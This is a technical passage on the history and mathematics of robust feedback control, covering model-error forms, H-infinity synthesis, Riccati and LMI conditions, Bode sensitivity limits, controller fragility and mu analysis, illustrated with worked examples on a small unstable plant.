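The form of the model error affects which plants a guarantee covers. In the additive form, a stable Δ leaves the plant's unstable poles where the model has them. In the multiplicative form, it can remove an unstable pole but not move one. A stable Δ in feedback around the plant can move an unstable pole. For example, it turns the plant 1/(s - 1) into 1/(s - 1 + Δ), so a constant Δ of -1 moves the pole from +1 to +2, where u = -2x just fails to stabilise the plant.

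Coprime-factor error also allows poles to move. The plant is written as a ratio N/D of two stable transfer functions with no common unstable zeros, each with its own error. For the small plant, the factors can be N = 1/(s + √2) and D = (s - 1)/(s + √2). A small stable change in D can move the plant's pole across the stability boundary.

The gap metric measures such errors with a single number between 0 and 1. It represents each plant as the set of all finite-energy input and output pairs the plant allows, and compares two plants by comparing their sets. Zames and El-Sakkary (1981), in *Unstable Systems and Feedback*, showed that the errors a feedback loop can tolerate are exactly those that are small in the gap.

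For the plants in the opening section, the gap is only 0.02 between 100/(s+1) and 100/(s-1), which behave almost identically under feedback, and above 0.85 between 100/(s+1) and the same plant with two extra 25-millisecond lags, which is unstable under the same feedback. The controller u = -2x stabilises every plant within a gap of 1/√10, about 0.32, of 1/(s-1). These numbers depend on the units of the input and output, so the designer has to scale the signals sensibly first.

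### Weights and the ignored lag

A single limit on ‖Δ‖∞ treats all frequencies alike, which makes it fail on the most ordinary modelling error. An actuator with time constant τ multiplies the command by 1/(τs+1). Its multiplicative error is

1/(τs+1) - 1 = -τs/(τs+1)

which is near 0 at low frequencies and approaches 1 in magnitude at high ones. Its norm is therefore 1 for every τ, even a microsecond, and the limit of 1/2 rules it out. Yet an error at very high frequencies does little harm, because |T(jω)| = 2/√(1+ω²) is tiny there.

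The remedy is a weight W, a known stable transfer function whose magnitude at each frequency is at least that of the largest possible error. The error is then WΔ, where Δ is unknown but satisfies ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 1, and M becomes -WT. The condition ‖WT‖∞ < 1 requires |T| to be less than 1/|W| at each frequency.

For the lag, the natural weight is W = τs/(τs+1), which also covers every shorter lag. Then

|W(jω)T(jω)| = |2τjω/((τjω+1)(jω+1))|

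has its peak at ω = 1/√τ, where it equals 2τ/(1+τ). The peak is below one exactly when τ is under 1 second, which is also the true stability limit. The symmetric disk margin in the previous section reached only 0.71 seconds on the same problem.

Taking the two gains separately would lose half of this range. To analyse a neglected fast actuator in a nonlinear loop, Teel and colleagues multiply the gain from a disturbance to the rate of change of the command by the gain of the actuator's dynamics. In the small loop these gains are 2 and τ, so their method proves stability for τ below 0.5 seconds. This limit is conservative because the first gain peaks at high frequencies and the second at zero frequency. However, the method needs no frequency response, so it works for nonlinear plants.

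Engineers get weights from repeated measurements or by calculating the largest error over a family of plants. If an actuator's strength k is only known to be between 0.1 and 10, the best nominal value is the midpoint, 5.05, and the weight is the constant 4.95/5.05, or 0.98. For the plant k/(s-1) with u = -cx, the weighted test then requires c to be above 10. This is exactly the condition for stability with the weakest actuator, since 0.1c must exceed 1.

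The weight typically rises with frequency. In a 1981 paper on loops with several inputs and outputs, Doyle and Stein describe error bounds that are far below 1 at low frequencies and grow past 1 at high ones because of time delays, diffusion and electromechanical resonances. Once the bound exceeds 1, the phase of the plant is completely unknown. Their bound also covers effects that the designer knows about but chooses to leave out of the model, such as a nonlinearity that the design method cannot handle.

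Where the weight is much larger than 1, the loop gain must be smaller than about 1/|W|. Feedback can guarantee good performance only at frequencies where the weight is below 1, so the weight largely determines how fast the closed loop can be.

With a simple weight, the test can prove much less robustness than the loop has. A pure delay of τ seconds has a multiplicative error of magnitude up to 2, so no lag weight covers even a short delay. The weight 2.2τs/(τs+1) covers all delays up to τ, and with it the test proves that the small loop tolerates a delay of 0.29 seconds, while the true limit is 0.60. Most of this gap arises because the weight is about twice as large as the actual error at low frequencies. Comparing 1/|T| with the actual error curve proves stability for delays up to 0.59 seconds.

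### Why the test is exact for unknown dynamics

Zames's theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a loop that fails it may still be stable. If Δ can be any stable linear system within the limit, the condition is also necessary, because whenever |M(jω)| reaches 1 at some frequency, some allowed Δ makes the loop unstable.

The small loop shows how to construct one. At ω = 1, T(j) = 1 - j, with magnitude 1.41. The loop oscillates at this frequency if 1 + ΔT = 0, which requires Δ(j) = -(1 + j)/2, a number of magnitude 0.71. The system

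Δ(s) = -0.71(s - 0.41)/(s + 0.41)

is stable, has magnitude 0.71 at every frequency, and has the required phase at ω = 1. The closed-loop poles become the roots of s² + 1, so the loop oscillates at constant amplitude. The lag with τ = 1 takes the same value, -(1 + j)/2, at ω = 1. That is why the weighted test found the true limit for lags: the lag's phase at that frequency happens to be the worst possible one.

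For plants with several inputs and outputs, Dahleh and colleagues use the same construction but replace the magnitude with the largest singular value of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

*Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996) identifies this necessity as what robust control added to the small-gain methods of the 1960s. Doyle and Stein stress that for truly unstructured errors the conditions are "not conservative" and put hard limits on loop gain. A failed test therefore means that either the design is unsafe for some plant in the set or the set contains plants that cannot occur, and the designer has to find out which.

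### What the test ignores

The test uses only the magnitude of the error, not its phase. If the actuator in the small loop is 60% too strong, the error of 0.6 exceeds the limit of 1/2, so the test does not certify stability, even though the loop is stable for every gain above 1/2.

Dahleh and colleagues mention an error whose phase is known to stay within 30 degrees of zero. In the small loop, the phase of T lies between 0 and -90 degrees at positive frequencies, so the phase of ΔT lies between -120 and 30 degrees. It never reaches 180 degrees, so no such error can destabilise the loop, however large it is. Zames's 1966 paper contains a theorem for such cases, which replaces the limit on gain with a condition called positivity. For a stable linear system, positivity means that the phase shift never exceeds 90 degrees.

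The test also ignores the structure of the uncertainty. An uncertain mass or spring constant is a single real number, but a full block Δ can represent linear dynamics of any order, so the set of modeled errors can be far larger than the actual uncertainty. The same happens when a plant has separate errors in its actuators and sensors and the designer combines them into one block. The structured singular value was invented to solve this problem.

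Choosing another form for the error sometimes removes the conservatism. In the small loop, the inverse multiplicative form covers the true range of actuator strengths, as the disk margin based on S did in the previous section. Finding a form whose disk fits the real errors takes both luck and skill from the designer.

### Zames's proposal of 1981

In the results so far, the controller was given and the norm only measured its robustness. In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, Zames (1981) proposed choosing the controller by minimising a norm.

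Zames had two objections to the quadratic cost of LQG theory. It assumes that the designer knows the spectrum of the disturbance, but a real disturbance may be any member of a set, such as any narrow-band signal between 20 hertz and 20 kilohertz in audio design. His more serious objection was that the quadratic size of a product of two systems can be large even when both factors are small, so it cannot be used to follow a model error around a loop. The gain avoids this problem because it obeys ‖PQ‖ ≤ ‖P‖‖Q‖, the inequality behind the small-gain theorem.

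Minimising ‖S‖∞ alone does not produce a useful controller. The loop gain of any real system fades at high frequencies, so S approaches 1 there and its norm is at least 1. For a stable plant, a controller that does nothing achieves this minimum. Zames showed that restricting the norm to a band of frequencies does not help either. The smallest achievable value is then either 1 or 0, and approaching 0 usually makes the sensitivity grow without limit outside the band. He therefore minimised ‖WS‖∞, with a weight W such as k/(s+k) that emphasises low frequencies.

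He also separated this problem from stabilisation. For a stable plant, the controller can contain a copy of the model and pass the difference between the measured and predicted outputs through a stable system Q. Any stable Q gives a stable loop if the model is exact, and every stabilising controller is equivalent to some such Q. The sensitivity becomes

S = 1 - PQ

so the designer looks for a Q that acts as an approximate inverse of the plant.

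A zero of the plant with positive real part limits how good this inverse can be. If P(z) = 0 at such a point, then S(z) = 1 for every Q, and ‖WS‖∞ cannot be smaller than |W(z)|. With a zero at s = 1 and the weight 1/(s+1), no controller can bring ‖WS‖∞ below 1/2. Zames showed that without such zeros, feedback can make the weighted sensitivity arbitrarily small if the model is exact.

Kwakernaak (1982), in *A condition for robust stabilizability*, used the same high-gain feedback to stabilise families of plants with one controller, even when their poles cross the stability boundary. The zeros must all stay in a bounded region with negative real parts, and for plants with one input and one output, the gain at very high frequencies must keep its sign. This result does not include the limit on high-frequency model error, because the family excludes lags and delays left out of the model.

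Zames changed the norm because of model error, and he showed that uncertainty about the plant reduces what feedback can achieve. The new norm judges a controller by the most harmful disturbance of a given energy, which is concentrated at the frequency where the gain peaks, while most real disturbances are spread over many frequencies. Doyle later admitted this drawback: "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything." The same norm could now bound both the model error and the effect of disturbances. Zames solved only simple cases of the minimisation, and a practical general solution took most of the 1980s.

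## H-infinity synthesis: the controller with the smallest worst-case gain (1981 to 2006)

By 1984 control theorists had a procedure that could, in principle, carry out Zames's minimisation for any linear plant. According to *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis, 1989), it involved several Riccati equations of increasing size and tended to produce complicated controllers with many states. The paper replaced those equations with two of the same size as those of LQG control. IEEE's overview *H infinity control* describes the paper as still the standard reference for H-infinity software.

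### The standard problem

The problem has two groups of inputs and two of outputs. The input w collects everything that arrives from outside, such as disturbances, sensor noise and commands, and u is the controller's input to the plant. The output z collects the signals that should stay small, usually errors and control effort, and y collects the measurements:

dx/dt = Ax + B₁w + B₂u

z = C₁x + D₁₂u  and  y = C₂x + D₂₁w

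The task is to find a controller from y to u that makes the loop internally stable and keeps the H-infinity norm from w to z below a given number γ. The designer includes the weights from the previous section in these equations, which engineers then call the generalised plant.

This problem covers both uses of the norm. If w is a disturbance, γ limits the errors that w can cause. If w is the output of an unknown block Δ whose input is z, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability for every Δ with a gain of at most 1/γ.

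For the small plant with a disturbance, dx/dt = x + u + w, let z = (x, u). The controller u = -kx gives x = w/(s + k - 1), and the size of z is √(1+k²) times that of x. The ratio is largest at zero frequency, so the norm is

√(1+k²)/(k-1)

The LQR gain for equal penalties on x² and u² is k = 2.414, and its norm is 1.848.

The worst-case gain also determines how much model error the loop can tolerate. If w represents model error, with w = δ₁x + δ₂u, the true plant is dx/dt = (1+δ₁)x + (1+δ₂)u. The loop is stable whenever √(δ₁² + δ₂²) is below 1/1.848, or 0.54. This limit is exact even for constant errors. If the plant's growth rate is 21% higher than in the model and the actuator delivers half its nominal force, the combined error is 0.54 and the state no longer decays.

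Raising k always lowers the norm, but the norm stays above 1. If it were 1 or less, the loop would be stable for every error smaller than 1, including the loss of 99.9% of the actuator's strength. But any fixed k leaves the loop unstable if the actuator is weak enough.

### A game against the disturbance

Choosing k by hand works only because this example has one unknown. The general method treats the problem as a game in which the designer picks u to make z small and an opponent picks w to make z large. The opponent's score is the energy in z minus γ² times the energy in w. If no w gives a positive score, the norm is at most γ.

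For the small plant, let X solve

2X + 1 - X²(1 - 1/γ²) = 0

This is the LQR equation with an extra term, X²/γ², for the opponent. Expanding the squares confirms that

x² + u² - γ²w² + d(Xx²)/dt = (u + Xx)² - γ²(w - Xx/γ²)²

When both sides are integrated from a state of rest, the left side becomes the opponent's profit plus Xx², which is not negative when X is positive. If the designer plays u = -Xx, the first square on the right disappears and the rest is never positive, so the opponent cannot profit. The opponent's best reply is w = Xx/γ², a push away from zero that grows with the offset.

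For γ = 2 the positive solution is X = 3.097. The worst disturbance is then 0.774x, and the state still decays like e^(-1.32t) under it. For γ of 1 or less, every real solution X is negative and the argument fails, which matches the limit found above. As γ goes to infinity, the worst disturbance goes to zero and X approaches the LQR gain.

| Design | Gain k | Norm | Tolerated error (1/norm) | Quadratic cost after an offset of 1 | Tolerated delay |
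|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 2.41 | 1.848 | 0.54 | 2.41 | 0.52 s |
| γ = 2 | 3.10 | 1.552 | 0.64 | 2.53 | 0.42 s |
| γ = 1.2 | 7.01 | 1.178 | 0.85 | 4.17 | 0.21 s |

Moving from LQR to γ = 2 raises the tolerated error by a fifth and the quadratic cost by only 5%. Moving to γ = 1.2 requires an initial push of 7 against an offset of 1, so an actuator with limited force reaches its limit much sooner. It also more than halves the tolerated delay, because z contains no signal that penalises fast action. A designer who cares about delay has to add a weight that does.

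The design for γ = 2 has a norm of 1.55 because the formula gives only one of the many controllers that meet the target. Any k above 2.22 meets the target, including the LQR gain.

### The two Riccati equations

With every state measured, the matrix version of the equation above is enough. In the general problem the controller sees only y, which is incomplete and noisy. Doyle and colleagues proved that a controller with norm below γ exists exactly when three conditions hold. The first two are that the equations

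AᵀX + XA + C₁ᵀC₁ + X(B₁B₁ᵀ/γ² - B₂B₂ᵀ)X = 0

AY + YAᵀ + B₁B₁ᵀ + Y(C₁ᵀC₁/γ² - C₂ᵀC₂)Y = 0

both have stabilising solutions with no negative eigenvalues. The remaining condition couples them:

ρ(XY) < γ²

where ρ is the largest magnitude of an eigenvalue. LQG theory has no such condition, since its regulator and its filter never conflict.

The coupling arises because the opponent in the game now also benefits from the designer's ignorance of the state. In the scalar case, a state x is worth Xx² to the opponent in the future, while hiding it at a distance e from the designer's estimate reduces the opponent's total by γ²e²/Y. If X is larger than γ²/Y, a large enough hidden offset always gives the opponent a net benefit.

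The controller resembles an LQG controller, but its copy of the model includes an estimate of the worst-case disturbance. Its correction gain also contains the factor (I - YX/γ²)⁻¹, which grows without limit as the coupling condition comes closer to failing.

If the sensor on the small plant measures x plus noise, and w includes this noise, the two equations are identical, so Y = X and the coupling condition reduces to X < γ. The value γ = 2 now fails because X is 3.097. The LQG controller for the same weights gives a norm of 5.37.

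No formula gives the smallest achievable γ in general, so software finds it by bisection. This works because both solutions shrink as γ grows, so every γ above the optimum passes the test and every γ below it fails. In this example, 2 fails and 4 passes, so the search starts between them. Then 3 passes, 2.5 fails, 2.75 passes and 2.625 fails, which places the optimum between 2.625 and 2.75. Here it can also be found by hand, as 1 + √3, or 2.732. The tolerated error is 1/2.732 = 0.37, about twice the 0.19 of the LQG design.

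For γ = 3 the formula gives the controller -34.4/(s + 14.3). As γ approaches 2.732, the pole moves to infinity and the controller approaches the constant gain u = -2.73y. A search that stops very close to the optimum produces a controller with needlessly fast dynamics, so designers usually stop at a slightly larger γ.

Researchers are still extending the method. *High Performance Computing of SDRE models with Discrete Kalman Filtering* (2026) applies the three conditions to nonlinear plants by holding the state fixed, solving the equations, and repeating this as the state changes. *Approximating technique for the solution to the H∞-optimal control problem* (2026) treats infinite-dimensional systems, where the main difficulty is solving the Riccati equation.

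### Linear matrix inequalities

In the 1990s control theorists rewrote the conditions as linear matrix inequalities, which are convex and so have no misleading local optima. For the small plant with its state measured, take Px² as a Lyapunov function and require

d(Px²)/dt + x² + u² < γ²w²

at every nonzero x and w. With u = -kx this becomes

2P(1-k) + 1 + k² + P²/γ² < 0

The product of the unknowns P and k is the obstacle, since convex solvers do not accept such products. Dividing by P² and changing the unknowns to Q = 1/P and m = k/P removes it:

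(Q + 1)² + (m - 1)² < 2 - 1/γ²

The allowed pairs now fill the part of a disk where Q is positive, and each gives a valid gain k = m/Q. The disk contains points with positive Q only if γ is above 1, the same limit as before.

The inequalities also handle some problems that the equations do not. Scherer (2013), in *Structured H∞-Optimal Control for Nested Interconnections*, derives convex conditions for certain nested arrangements of subsystems and argues that reducing these problems to Riccati equations seems impossible. A drawback of the inequalities is that the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of states.

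### High-order controllers and direct search

Practising engineers objected to the controllers' complexity. The formula gives a controller with as many states as the generalised plant, weights included, whereas industry mostly uses simple controllers such as PID, which combines the error, its integral and its derivative. For a plant with 50 states, one input and one measurement, the full controller has 2,601 coefficients, while a PID controller with a filtered derivative has four. Apkarian and Noll (2019), in *Optimization-based control design techniques and tools*, add that shrinking a large controller after the design is prone to failure.

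The change of variables that made the problem convex no longer works when the controller's structure is fixed in advance. Around 2000, researchers tried to handle the resulting products of unknowns directly, but they still had to search for a Lyapunov matrix, which has over 1,300 unknowns for the PID controller and the 50-state plant.

In 2006 Pierre Apkarian and Dominikus Noll published a method that searches only over the controller's parameters. It computes the norm for a trial controller, finds a direction that lowers it, and repeats. Ordinary gradient descent can stall because the norm is a maximum over frequency. In the small plant with the noisy sensor, the controller u = -κy has a norm of 2.91 at κ = 2.5, with the peak at zero frequency. At κ = 3 the norm is 3, which the gain approaches at high frequencies. The largest gain shifts from zero frequency to high frequencies at κ = 2.73,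 where the graph of the norm against κ has a corner and so no gradient. The method therefore builds a local model from several slopes and shortens its step when that model is inaccurate.

Apkarian and Noll acknowledge that the search finds only a local optimum, so a better controller of the same structure may exist. The robustness guarantee still holds because the final controller's norm can be computed however the controller was found. The method has been part of the engineering software MATLAB since 2010, and its users include the teams behind the Rosetta spacecraft and the Ariane 6 launcher. *Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H-infinity synthesis* (2025) builds on the method.

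### Limits that no controller escapes

A better optimiser cannot remove limits that come from the plant. The most general one is Bode's sensitivity integral. If the loop gain falls faster than 1/ω at high frequencies, every stabilising controller satisfies

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the loop's unstable poles)

with the integral running over all positive frequencies. Where S is below 1, feedback reduces errors, and the logarithm is negative. The gain there has to be paid for by amplification at other frequencies, and an unstable plant adds a fixed extra charge. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move it but not get rid of any.

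The small loop with u = -2x has |S| = 1 at every frequency, so the integral of ln|S| is zero. This requires the loop gain to keep falling only like 1/ω at all high frequencies. Any actuator lag, however short, raises the integral to π. A lag of 0.1 seconds spreads this over a wide band, and |S| peaks at 1.22. With a lag of 0.5 seconds, the peak is 3.

A designer might hope to spread the amplification so thinly over an unlimited range that it does no harm. Stein's answer is that the loop would then have to follow its design precisely far above the available bandwidth Ωa, so the amplification has to fit below Ωa. Suppose |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, stays at its peak M until Ωa and equals 1 beyond. For one unstable pole p, the integral gives

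M = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωa)

For the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, Stein used p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωa = 40 radians per second, which gives a peak of about 1.7. The best phase margin he could reach with such a shape was 35 degrees, but the requirement was 45. Several design teams had failed to meet the requirement and had argued for years about why, and the aircraft flew under a relaxed requirement.

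Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, repeated the calculation at NASA with detailed models of the X-29. The figure of 40 was about right for the aircraft's backup controller, but contrary to Stein's view, the available bandwidth depended on the control law as well as the actuators. Without the phase lead that the control law added, the available bandwidth was at most about 25. In one flight condition the peak of S was 2.7. Grauer concludes that the formula is useful for insight but too imprecise to set requirements.

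Unstable poles also conflict with delay. At an unstable pole p of the plant, S is 0 and T is 1. If the loop contains a delay of τ seconds, T contains the factor e^(-sτ). Dividing it out changes no magnitude on the frequency axis, but raises the value at p to e^(pτ), and a stable function's peak is at least as large as its value at any such point. Hence

‖T‖∞ ≥ e^(pτ)

A controller that balances a one-metre stick with a delay of 0.2 seconds can tolerate a multiplicative error of at most about 54%. For a ten-centimetre stick the limit is 14%.

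The same argument covers a plant with an unstable pole p and a zero z with positive real part, where S must be 0 at p and 1 at z:

‖S‖∞ ≥ |z + p|/|z - p|

When the two lie close together, no controller has decent margins.

### H-infinity loop shaping

Choosing weights on closed-loop signals takes experience, and many engineers prefer to think about the loop gain, as Bode did. *A loop-shaping design procedure using H∞ synthesis* (McFarlane and Glover, 1992) combined loop-gain design with H-infinity synthesis. The designer first multiplies the plant by simple weights W₁ and W₂ so that the gain is high at low frequencies and low at high ones, without worrying about stability. H-infinity synthesis then finds the controller K for the shaped plant W₂PW₁ that tolerates the largest coprime-factor error. The final controller is W₁KW₂.

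The synthesis also yields b_opt, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the size of the coprime-factor error the best controller tolerates. It can be computed without a search over γ. Lecture slides from Louisiana State University, *H∞ Loop Shaping Design*, recommend changing the weights if b_opt is far below 1.

For the small plant without weights, b_opt is 0.38, and the gain k = 2.41 attains it. The controller u = -2x reaches 0.32. With a constant weight of 0.2, b_opt drops to 0.10, because the specified loop gain is below 1 at every frequency and such a loop cannot stabilise the plant. With a weight of 5, b_opt rises to 0.63. Designers can therefore use b_opt to identify a loop shape that the plant does not permit before they build a controller. It measures robustness relative to the shaped plant, so they still need to check the controller against the errors expected in the real one. MathWorks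 documents a ready-made function for calculating b_opt in *Loop shaping design using Glover-McFarlane method*.

### Are the optimal controllers fragile?

The guarantees so far assume that the controller runs exactly as designed, but computers round numbers and analogue components have tolerances. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, gave examples in which "vanishingly small" changes to the coefficients of an optimal or robust controller destabilised the loop. They added that this fragility usually shows up as very poor gain and phase margins.

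Their first example was the plant (s-1)/(s²-s-2), with a controller designed to tolerate the largest possible increase in gain. The loop remained stable with the gain at up to 3.5 times its design value, but a 0.08% reduction in gain or an extra phase lag of 0.17 degrees destabilised it.

Pertti Mäkilä replied in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (1998) that the problem was well known, that the examples were badly chosen, and that a different criterion or a different implementation would fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with each of these points in a response printed with the comment.

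Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, reworked the examples. They found that the first controller came from an inaccurate calculation, but the corrected version still tolerates errors of only 0.14% in its coefficients. They attribute this to the design criterion, because maximising the permitted increase in gain pushes the Nyquist curve away from the critical point on one side and towards it on the other. Minimising ‖S‖∞ on the same plant gives a controller that tolerates 14% errors in every coefficient and gains from 0.75 to 1.5 times nominal, with a phase margin of 19 degrees.

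Those margins are still modest because of the pole-zero bound. The plant has an unstable pole at 2 and a zero at 1, so ‖S‖∞ is at least 3 for every controller. A peak of exactly 3 guarantees gain limits of 0.75 and 1.5 and a phase margin of 19 degrees. Part of the apparent fragility therefore comes from the plant.

Moreira and Basilio also dispute how fragility is measured. For a magnetic suspension, Keel and Bhattacharyya's margin allowed coefficient errors of only about 10⁻¹³ per cent. The margin is the size of the smallest destabilising change divided by the length of the whole coefficient vector. Here the coefficients range from about a thousand to nearly 10¹⁸, and the smallest destabilising change is an 80% error in one of the smallest coefficients, which is negligible beside the largest. If all coefficients may vary by the same percentage, the loop tolerates errors of up to 6.58%.

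The reply is convincing for these examples, but a carelessly chosen design criterion can still produce a controller that no one could implement. Keel and Bhattacharyya returned to the subject in a 2016 tutorial, *Robustness and fragility of high order controllers*. A designer can guard against rounding errors in the controller's coefficients by treating them as part of the model error, with a separate small unknown for each coefficient.

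## The structured singular value and mu analysis (1982 to today)

The natural way to describe model error is to give each uncertain coefficient, actuator or spring its own small unknown, but the small-gain test treats them as one combined unknown. In 1982 John Doyle published a measure that keeps them separate, the structured singular value, written mu. Mu analysis computes how much model error with a known structure a control loop can tolerate, and mu synthesis searches for a controller that tolerates more.

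### Errors in separate blocks

An aircraft model may contain an uncertain mass, an actuator with an unknown lag and a flexible mode of uncertain frequency. When the engineer pulls these unknown parts out of the loop, they lie along the diagonal of one large matrix Δ. The other entries are zero because the error in the mass has no direct connection to the error in the actuator. The small-gain test covers every Δ of a given size, including those with nonzero entries off the diagonal.

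The small plant dx/dt = x + u with u = -2x shows what this costs. Let the actuator multiply its command by 1 + δ₁ and the sensor multiply its reading by 1 + δ₂. The loop is stable as long as (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) is above 1/2, so both errors can reach 29% at once. At zero frequency, the known part of the loop is

M = [[-2, 2], [1, -2]]

The largest singular value of M is 3.56, so the small-gain test allows errors of up to 1/3.56, or 28%. This is nearly the true limit, but only because of the choice of units. If the sensor reports centimetres instead of metres, and the engineer divides the controller gain by 100 to compensate, the loop behaves exactly as before, but M becomes [[-2, 0.02], [100, -2]]. Its largest singular value is then about 100, and the test allows errors of only 1%.

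The test now allows for an error that cannot happen, because the machine has no direct path from the sensor's input to the actuator's output. An off-diagonal entry of 0.01 in Δ would add a hundredth of the sensor's input to the actuator's output. This would add 0.01 × 100x = x to the force on the plant, just enough to stop the state from decaying.

### The definition of mu

A block structure lists the blocks on the diagonal of Δ and their sizes. A block is either a full matrix of unknown entries or a single unknown number repeated along the diagonal, as when the same mass appears in several equations. For a given structure,

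mu(M) = 1 / min{ σ(Δ) : det(I - MΔ) = 0 }

where σ is the largest singular value and the minimum runs only over matrices Δ with that structure. When the determinant is zero, signals can circulate between M and Δ with no outside input. If no Δ of the structure makes it zero, mu is 0.

Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, show that if Δ is one full block, mu is the largest singular value of M and the small-gain test is exact. If Δ is a single repeated complex number, mu is the spectral radius, the largest magnitude of an eigenvalue of M. For every other structure of complex blocks, mu lies between these two values.

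The matrix

M = [[0, 10], [0.1, 0]]

with two separate 1×1 blocks shows how far apart they can be. Here det(I - MΔ) = 1 - δ₁δ₂, which is zero only if the product of the errors is 1. At least one of them must then have magnitude 1 or more, so mu is 1. The largest singular value is 10, so the small-gain test is pessimistic by a factor of ten.

Mu is not a norm, because it can violate the triangle inequality. The matrices [[0, 10], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0.1, 0]] both have mu equal to 0, since neither closes a loop through the two errors. Their sum, M, has mu equal to 1.

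### An upper bound from rescaling

The definition does not give a practical way to calculate mu, so engineers compute an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound uses a diagonal matrix D with one positive number for each full block. Such a D commutes with Δ, so DΔD⁻¹ = Δ. Replacing M by DMD⁻¹ therefore leaves mu unchanged, but it changes the largest singular value. Every choice of D gives a valid bound:

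mu(M) ≤ σ(DMD⁻¹)

In the example, D = diag(0.1, 1) turns M into [[0, 1], [1, 0]], whose largest singular value is 1, exactly mu. D-scaling is equivalent to changing the units of the signals entering and leaving each error. In the small loop, the best scaling gives both off-diagonal entries a magnitude of √2, whether the sensor uses metres or centimetres. The bound is then 2 + √2, or about 3.41, and its reciprocal is the true limit of 29%.

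Finding the best D is a convex problem. With X = D², the condition σ(DMD⁻¹) < β becomes the linear matrix inequality M*XM - β²X < 0, where M* is the conjugate transpose of M.

The best upper bound often equals mu. Joe Wall and other engineers at Honeywell noticed that the upper and lower bounds usually agreed within a few per cent before anyone could explain why. Packard and Doyle prove that the upper bound is exact for every M when 2S + F ≤ 3, where S is the number of repeated complex blocks and F the number of full ones. Raymond Redheffer had proved this for two full blocks in 1959, but few control engineers knew of his work until mu theory was well developed.

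Beyond that limit, the upper bound can be larger than mu. Packard and Doyle construct a matrix with four 1×1 blocks for which the best upper bound is 1 and mu is about 0.873. The gap can be wider with repeated blocks. In one family of examples, the bound approaches 2.41 while mu is 1.

### A lower bound from power iteration

Any Δ of the right structure that makes the determinant zero gives a lower bound on mu. Packard and Doyle show that mu equals the largest spectral radius of QM over all matrices Q of the same structure whose blocks are unitary, meaning that they preserve the length of vectors. But a search over Q can stop at a local maximum, so in practice it gives only a lower bound.

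The usual search for a lower bound on mu resembles the power method, which finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The version for mu multiplies one vector by M and another by M*, and after each multiplication it adjusts the blocks of each vector to match those of the other. If the vectors converge, their growth factor per step is a lower bound on mu, and the vectors yield a destabilising Δ.

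The iteration can also converge to a value below mu or fail to converge. For M = [[0, 10], [0.1, 0]] and starting vectors of equal entries, it returns to its starting point every second step, with growth factors alternating between 7.07 and 0.14. This happens because M has two eigenvalues of equal magnitude, 1 and -1. The spectral radius of M, 1, gives the exact lower bound directly. Packard and Doyle report that the iteration works well on the frequency responses of actual control loops.

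For a dynamic loop, the engineer computes both bounds on mu for M(jω) at many frequencies. The loop stays stable for every stable linear Δ with the given structure whose H-infinity norm is below 1 divided by the peak of mu. If the upper bound peaks below 1, the loop is stable for the whole uncertainty set. If the lower bound exceeds 1 at any frequency, the search that computed it has found a plant in the set that makes the loop unstable.

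### Performance as one more block

Mu also covers robust performance. Suppose the specification for the small loop requires |S| to stay below 2 at every frequency, for every actuator error of up to 20%. Without any error, |S| is 1. The specification can be written as the norm bound ‖0.5S‖∞ < 1 for every plant in the set.

The small-gain theorem is exact for a single full block, so the bound holds if and only if the loop would remain stable with any fictitious block Δₚ, of norm at most 1, feeding the weighted tracking error back to the reference. The loop therefore meets the specification for every actuator error Δ if and only if it remains stable for every pair of Δ and Δₚ, which is a mu test with one extra block. Packard and Doyle call the general result the Main Loop Theorem.

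For a loop with one input and one output, mu equals |W₁S| + |W₂T|, where W₁ is the performance weight and W₂ the size of the model error. In the small loop this is 0.5 + 0.2 × 2/√(1+ω²), which peaks at 0.9, so the specification holds with some margin. |S| stays below 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, for actuator errors of up to 0.2/0.9, or 22%.

A system can pass separate tests of performance on the nominal model and stability on the uncertainty set and still miss its performance specification for some model in the set. If the specification were |S| < 1.43, the two terms would be 0.7 and 0.4. Both are below 1, but their sum is 1.1, and a 20% loss of actuator strength raises |S| to 1.67, above the limit.

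Mu scales the model error and the specification together, so to find the largest actuator error that still satisfies |S| < 2, the engineer holds Δₚ at size 1 and enlarges only Δ. This gives the skewed structured singular value, which here corresponds to an error of 25%.

### D-K iteration

Mu synthesis looks for the controller K with the smallest peak of mu. No direct method exists, so designers minimise the upper bound by alternating between K and D:

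1. Set D to the identity and design K by H-infinity synthesis.
2. Keep K and find the best D at each frequency on a grid.
3. Fit stable transfer functions with stable inverses to these values of D.
4. Attach D and D⁻¹ to the generalised plant and design a new K by H-infinity synthesis.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the bound is low enough or stops falling.

Each round adds the states of the fitted D to the generalised plant, and therefore to the controller. Some recent methods run the same alternation using measured data instead of a model.

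Finding the controller K for a fixed scaling D is a convex problem, and so is finding D for a fixed K, but finding both together is not. Packard and Doyle show this with a static example where a 3×3 matrix M depends on a free matrix Q, which represents the controller. The scalings for which some Q brings the bound below 1 form two separate thin regions.

Running the iteration on their example shows the consequence. With D equal to the identity, the best Q brings the largest singular value down to 10, and one such Q gives

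M = [[0, 0, 7.07], [0, 0, 7.07], [0.71, 0.71, 0]]

Rescaling lowers the bound to 3.16, which equals mu for this matrix. No Q gives a lower bound with the new scaling, so the iteration stops. But another Q produces a matrix in which the first error feeds the third and the third feeds the second, with no path back. No errors of any size can destabilise that loop, so its mu is 0.

Real designs are rarely this extreme, and Packard and Doyle note that engineers have used the method successfully in many applications. As with direct search, the guarantee holds even if the method does not reach the optimum.

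### Real parameters and narrow peaks

The blocks so far could be complex, which suits unmodelled dynamics of unknown phase. A spring constant is a real number, and treating it as complex can be very pessimistic. Take a weight on a spring with 1% of critical damping and an uncertain stiffness:

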